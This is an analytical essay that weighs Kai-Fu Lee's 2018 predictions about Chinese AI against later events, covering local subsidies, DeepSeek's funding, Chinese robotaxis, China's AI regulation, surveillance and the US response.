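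Formal rules have probably changed local governments' behavior more than rebukes have. In 2020 the finance ministry targeted funds that left money idle or missed their fundraising minimums. In January 2025 the State Council's general office told local governments not to set up investment funds to attract companies, which had been the purpose of many existing funds. The average number of new government funds had already fallen from 238 a year in 2013–2018 to 115 a year from 2019. Beraja and colleagues attribute the drop to tighter regulation and a slower economy.

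Beijing could also change what it rewards. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Keyu Jin*, Jin, an economist at the London School of Economics, recalls that mayors did little about pollution when reducing it competed with growth. They acted once Beijing counted pollution against them, and the air improved within a few years. Beijing could similarly grade officials on how much customers use their computing centres. Usage would be harder to check than air quality, which Beijing can measure itself, and Beijing would have to stop local governments from inflating the figures by running pointless work on their machines.

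### Who paid for DeepSeek

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model made it famous in early 2025, was financed by its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund rather than by local industrial policy. It closed its first outside funding round only in June 2026, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that Liang supplied about 20 billion of the roughly 51 billion yuan himself, while the national AI fund contributed only 0.98 billion.

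State investors put much more money into DeepSeek that autumn. The company raised another 105.5 billion yuan, about 27% of it from state investors, up from 2% in the first round, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). That works out to around 28 billion yuan of state money. The investors included China Mobile and China Telecom, which belong to the central government. Second-round investors received no votes, so the state helped pay for DeepSeek's expansion without gaining formal control through those shares.

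DeepSeek's funding reversed the pattern that Beraja and colleagues found, in which a government fund picks an obscure company and private investors follow. DeepSeek's private backers took the risk, and state investors arrived once the company was famous. Hangzhou may still have helped in ways that don't show up in a list of shareholders, such as cheap premises, tax relief or a good supply of graduates. But DeepSeek would count as a return on local AI spending only if that help had made a real difference. Because DeepSeek had a hedge fund's backing, this is less likely than it would be for a company that needed a city's money to survive.

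### Do the winners pay for the losers?

Testing Lee's claim that the local governments' response was "highly inefficient and extraordinarily effective" would require comparing all the local spending with the value it added. Even if the value was greater, the money might have done more good if spent on universities, hospitals or lower taxes. MacroPolo's Sheehan expected tens of billions of dollars in waste and corruption, and said officials were betting that AI would be worth far more. He cited a consulting firm's forecast that AI would add $7 trillion to China's economy by 2030. Most of that $7 trillion might have arrived without local subsidies, so the waste should not be compared with the full amount.

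A list of famous winners is likely to exaggerate what the subsidies achieved, because the strongest companies could often have found money elsewhere. Suppose a city gives 5 each to 20 start-ups, 19 of them fail, and the last brings the city benefits worth 300. If that company had a 70% chance of succeeding without help, the subsidies added at most 90 in expected value, less than the 100 the city spent.

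Lee reasonably replies that a high failure rate isn't evidence of a bad policy, because venture returns are extremely uneven and one enormous success can pay for a hundred failures. He contrasts China with the United States, where the bankruptcy of Solyndra, a solar-panel maker with a federal loan guarantee, became a political scandal. Politicians who fear such a scandal may refuse investments worth making. Jin's account of electric cars gives Lee some support. She doubts that China needed 80 cities making them, but credits the same competition among local governments with producing its great electric-car companies.

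The reply works best for small stakes in young companies, where a city can lose only its investment and the possible gain has no obvious limit. But guiding funds put most of their money into older companies, and a city that caps its gain gives up most of the profit from a big success, so it has to recover its losses through taxes and jobs. The reply is weakest for the computing centres that now receive so much of the money. A centre can't earn a hundred times its cost, because its income stops growing once customers have rented every chip. The profit from a full centre in Ulanqab therefore can't cover the losses from many idle ones elsewhere.

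## Techno-utilitarianism and the Western picture of an AI race

Lee's patience with failed bets fits his broader claim that China's government is "techno-utilitarian". In his 2018 interview with the McKinsey Global Institute, he summed up its attitude to new technology as "Let's get the technology out there", then correct problems as they come up. Western countries, he said, prefer to argue first about privacy, security, bias and whether anyone can explain the AI's decisions.

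Lee uses "techno-utilitarianism" to describe three features of Chinese governance. Officials let companies deploy a technology before anyone has settled the disputes about privacy or jobs. They suffer less than American politicians do when a public investment fails. They also rebuild roads, and even whole cities, to suit the technology.

Lee writes that American politics "aggressively punishes missteps or waste in funding technological upgrades". His example is Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011. Republicans in Congress investigated its $535 million loan, which became an issue in the 2012 presidential campaign.

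But Chinese officials also fear blame. State companies like guiding funds partly because they can defend any losses as obedience to policy. Officials therefore probably risk less blame when a fashionable project fails than when an unusual one does, which encourages them to copy others more than to take risks.

### Driverless vehicles

Lee gave China and the United States even odds in driverless vehicles, and he thought China's odds were that good only because of its policies. Both countries now have driverless taxis that carry paying passengers, including Waymo in the United States and Baidu's Apollo Go in China. Apollo Go had covered more than 240 million driverless kilometres by the time Baidu reported its second-quarter results, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

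Several Chinese companies are expanding quickly. Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*), though it is only testing in some of them, such as London. Pony AI reports a fleet of 2,768 robotaxis and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year in *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide, one of Lee's investments, had more than 1,800 vehicles in July (虎嗅网, 2026, *小马智行*).

These businesses are still expensive to run. Pony made an operating loss of $68.7 million in the third quarter on revenue of $44.6 million. Its newest cars cover their own costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, but that calculation excludes research and the expense of starting in a new city.

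Lee's forecast of even odds looks reasonable, but his reasoning has held up less well. He expected caution to slow adoption in America, while early adoption gave China the data it needed to catch up with better American technology. But American rules didn't keep Waymo off the streets, so its cars have been collecting data too.

The roads built for self-driving cars seem to have mattered little. Lee told Knowledge at Wharton that Chinese governments were building cities the size of Chicago with one layer of road for pedestrians and another for cars. He thought such projects were "just what the AI industry needs". Pony's robotaxis now serve more than 1,000 square kilometres of Guangzhou, a crowded old city, and in September 2026 they began carrying invited passengers without a driver in Zagreb. Sensors in a highway may help a car, but a company that wants to sell its service abroad has to build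 cars that can drive without them.

Weak opposition from drivers hasn't been enough to put driverless trucks ahead of driverless taxis in China. Trucks should have been the easiest case for Lee, who said no truckers' union would slow them down there. Pony's trucks did earn more than its robotaxis in 2024, $40.4 million compared with $7.3 million. But in November 2026 the company was still deploying autonomous trucks at Jiangmen and at a port area in Shenzhen, and regular commercial service there was only planned.

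The officials had a real problem to correct after 31 March 2026, when Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of the road across Wuhan, where the company runs its largest driverless operation. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) puts the number at about a hundred. One passenger waited ten minutes for help that the screen had promised in five, then pressed an emergency button and got out. Nobody was hurt, and the police blamed a system failure.

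Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan. The Chinese authorities froze robotaxi permits for months. Tessier (2026) reports in *Robotaxis en Chine* that Momenta, another Chinese company, received a test licence in Shenzhen as the freeze ended in July. The freeze can't have been immediate and complete, because Pony obtained a licence in Guangzhou in April. Apollo Go's cars returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts in August. By early September, Baidu still hadn't publicly explained what went wrong.

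This is recognisably the approach Lee described, in which companies deploy first and officials correct later. But American companies also put driverless cars on the road before solving every problem. FintecDaily reports that in December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped where they were. Local rules require driverless cars to have a safe fallback like this.

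### From light regulation to permission first

When Lee published the book, he could point to technology companies that Chinese regulators mostly left alone. He told Knowledge at Wharton that WeChat, Tencent's app for messages, payments and much else, would probably run into antitrust trouble in America, but "in China, it's allowed to run". He admitted to the Council on Foreign Relations that China hadn't enforced its antitrust laws much. He thought competition kept companies in check instead, since every large Chinese company was trying to invade every other's market.

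Two years later Beijing decided that competition wasn't enough. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021 for abusing its market position. That July they ordered app stores to remove Didi, the ride-hailing company, days after it listed in New York.

Lee described corrections made as problems arise, but the problems with the platforms had been obvious for years before the government acted. A defender of Lee could still call this a large course correction, because the government let the platforms grow and acted after it saw that they had become monopolies. Even so, a founder in 2019 couldn't have known which ordinary business practices regulators would punish in 2021. That uncertainty can discourage investment as much as a strict rule published in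 advance.

With generative AI, the Chinese government reversed the order that Lee described. Companies need its permission before they launch a new model, according to The Wire China, and they must label synthetic content and train on "legitimate data". An April 2023 draft of the rules would have made developers responsible for the truth of their training material. The final version took effect that August, with a softer requirement and an exemption for systems that companies don't offer to the public. These changes fit Lee's picture of a government that wants the technology to spread, but the need for permission doesn't. American companies released their chatbots without seeking permission.

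Western officials and executives were slow to notice China's tightening regulation. In 2021, in the middle of the crackdown, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned a US Senate hearing that regulation might slow American companies while China moved faster, though Chinese developers already faced stricter rules than American ones.

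Chinese officials probably treat cars and chatbots differently because of who is at risk. They have been permissive when the risk falls on individuals, such as drivers who could lose their livelihoods to robotaxis or passersby who lose privacy to street cameras. They have been cautious when the Party is at risk, as it is when a chatbot can discuss the Tiananmen Square protests with millions of people. Lee saw this caution at Google China, where the company and the government clashed over what the government required of a search engine.

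### Who bears the costs

In philosophy, utilitarianism means adding up everybody's gains and losses and counting each person equally. Lee's term "techno-utilitarian" suggests that China's government does this for technology. He doesn't explain who weighs the gains and losses, or what people can do if officials leave their losses out. For example, Lee treats the absence of a truckers' union as an advantage for China, and it may help China move faster. But a union is also how truck drivers make others take their losses into account, and a government that never hears from them can't know that the benefits outweigh those losses.

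Surveillance is a more serious case. Lee's firm, Sinovation, invested in the face-recognition company Megvii in 2013 and 2014. In 2021 the US Treasury restricted American investment in Megvii, accusing it of helping the Chinese government repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the far west of the country. Megvii denied this and, according to The Wire China, has since come off the Treasury's list of restricted companies. Xiao Qiang, who studies the Chinese internet at Berkeley, told the magazine that social control is the government's first priority for AI, and called Lee "a player in Chinese digital authoritarianism".

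Lee usually replies that privacy is one good among several. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that, as a cancer patient in remission, he would happily donate all his medical records but wouldn't want his family photographs shared. He also said that a city with many cameras may have a lot of crime, so its people get safety in return for lost privacy, though he added that he wasn't saying what was right or wrong. Weighing privacy against other goods makes sense for medical records, which a patient can choose to give, but it doesn't help a Uyghur who loses privacy to the police and gets no safety in return.

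Lee has also argued that Chinese people don't mind face recognition. In The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig*, he was confident that a hundred passers-by in a Chinese city would have no worries about it. But he added that some of them might think nothing could be done and others might not know the dangers, in which case their lack of worry would not amount to consent.

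When an audience member at the Council on Foreign Relations asked directly about AI and repression, Lee said that no government consulted him and left the rest of the question unanswered. In a 2019 PBS documentary, he called the balance between safety and rights "a tricky issue, for every country". That is true, but in some countries courts and newspapers can expose abuses. Lee has investments in China and has had a social media account suspended there, so he may not feel free to say more.

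### What Washington took from the book

The book reached number six on the New York Times bestseller list, and its cover carried praise from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. US senators had read advance copies. Powerful people therefore knew of the book, but it's harder to show that it changed their minds. The 2017 plan had already alarmed foreigners. In November 2017, ten months before the book came out, Schmidt told a Washington conference that China would catch up in AI by 2020 and dominate the industry by 2030.

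Schmidt later wrote the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020) with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist whom Lee had guided around Beijing's technology district. The paper shows most clearly how the book was received. They call the book's summary of China's AI effort "insightful" but give a rather different account themselves.

In their version, President Xi Jinping reacted personally to a Go champion's defeat, set targets for 2020 and 2025, named five companies as national champions, and provided "massive funding for specific projects". In Lee's version, the central government issued a plan, supplied no money that he knew of, and left mayors and investors to respond. The paper's notes credit Lee with the idea of a "Sputnik moment", but cite a report by Greg Allen, an American defence analyst, for the five champions. Lee's account of competing cities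 appears in only one sentence in the paper, about installing road sensors and surveillance cameras.

Allison and Schmidt were careless with other details too. A published extract from Lee's book calls AlphaGo's 2017 match against the Chinese champion Ke Jie the "Sputnik moment", but the paper uses the term for the 2016 match against the Korean player Lee Sedol. It later says AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2017. The paper also says investment in Chinese AI start-ups overtook American investment twelve months after Xi's directive, but the figure is for 2017 and the plan came out in July of that year. It reports nearly the same split for 2018, when ABI Research put the United States ahead.

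The paper's treatment of public opinion is worse. In a passage about health, safety and the "surveillance state", Allison and Schmidt write that Chinese people willing to share personal data outnumber the unwilling by five to one. That ratio comes from a January 2017 survey question about sharing data "in exchange for benefits or rewards", which is closer to signing up for a shop's loyalty card than to accepting police cameras. Of the Chinese internet users who answered, 38% were willing and 8% were not, so more than half were in neither group.

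Lee's influence is easier to see in the paper's argument about data. Allison and Schmidt expect China to have the advantage if the next decade is an "era of implementation", and America if new breakthroughs matter more. They also repeat his comparison of China's data to Saudi Arabia's oil. These are Lee's ideas with the same conditions attached, but the paper's headline and its call to "win" leave readers with a much simpler message.

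Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on strategy and to which the paper offers its recommendations. The commission's chairman therefore knew Lee's work, but he held his view of China before he could have read the book, so the connection doesn't show that Lee shaped the commission's advice. The paper relies for the 2017 plan's targets on testimony that Jeffrey Ding gave to a different congressional commission, and Ding was sceptical of the whole picture of an AI race.

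### A race, or parallel universes

Lee often rejected the idea of a race. "Well, it's not really a race," he told Knowledge at Wharton, describing two "parallel universes" that each made progress. Chinese investors fund Chinese companies that sell to Chinese customers, so their success needn't hurt American companies. At a conference that The Register covered, he said he wanted to avoid Cold War metaphors because AI was more like electricity than a nuclear weapon.

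The same book has "Superpowers" and "New World Order" in its title, and Lee forecast on the same tour that China would take the lead. Fortune's 2018 review reasonably found an "alarming prospect" in the book, with two powers confronting each other and smaller countries forced into rival blocs. Readers had grounds to see a race, but those who did left out Lee's qualification, and with it his reason for thinking that both countries could gain.

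Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford scholars whom the Belfer Center paper cites, argued against Chinese dominance in *China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance*, published in Foreign Affairs in June 2020. They argue that data are useful only for narrow purposes. Millions of records of what people buy for dinner can't be used to train a program to design drugs, nor can street camera footage be used to train a car to drive. They also point out that Americans in the 1980s expected Japan to overtake them in computers, but Japan caught up by improving existing technology and then failed to produce the next one.

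Ding's objection addresses a more central part of Lee's theory. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) had already reported his argument that outsiders exaggerated China's strength. In his testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), he distinguished a country's ability to innovate from its ability to spread a technology through the economy. Judged by the second ability, he said, China was "far from being a science and technology superpower". The China Leadership Monitor makes the same criticism, naming Allison and Schmidt as judging China by its research and development.

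Lee thinks Americans discover things and the Chinese are good at putting them to use, while Ding thinks putting them to use is China's weakness. They may be looking at different industries. Lee's best examples are phone apps, which one company can deliver to a billion people. But he told the McKinsey Global Institute that American companies were five years or more ahead in AI for banks, insurers and most other businesses, because Chinese firms hadn't yet digitised and organised their data. Lee therefore agrees with Ding about a large part of the economy.

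### The five-year forecast

In September 2018 Lee wrongly predicted that China would lead the world in AI in five years. In March 2023, six months before the deadline, China's science minister, Wang Zhigang, conceded that "China must wait" for results like ChatGPT's, as The Nation's *China’s Race to Become an AI Superpower* reports. Chinese researchers at the time thought their language models were at least two or three years behind.

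Lee said that if anything overturned the book's argument, it would probably come from Google. Google researchers had already published the work that did so, a 2017 paper introducing the transformer, the network design on which OpenAI later built ChatGPT. Language models learn mostly from text, so the payment and delivery records that Lee thought would put China ahead were little help. The breakthrough favoured America, as Lee had said the next one probably would.

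The Wire China published its profile of Lee in January 2025, when this seemed settled. The profile quoted Arun Sundararajan, a business professor at New York University, who called the prediction "premature", and reported that China's AI sector was a quarter the size of America's. A few days later DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time and that anyone could download.

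Chinese companies have since taken the lead in models with downloadable weights, the numbers users need to run a model themselves. That makes China look much stronger than it did to Lee's critics in 2023. His forecast was still wrong, because American companies remained ahead at the end of the five years.

At a Hong Kong forum in January 2025, Lee predicted that it would be the year of AI apps and that people would "see China shine again", because Chinese companies already made better phone apps. His own company, 01.AI, hoped to sell AI apps. He had also grown more pessimistic about the parallel universes he once thought harmless. He said he had started 01.AI because Chinese people and businesses had no access to American models and might otherwise fall far behind, and he accused the United States of suppressing other countries' technology.
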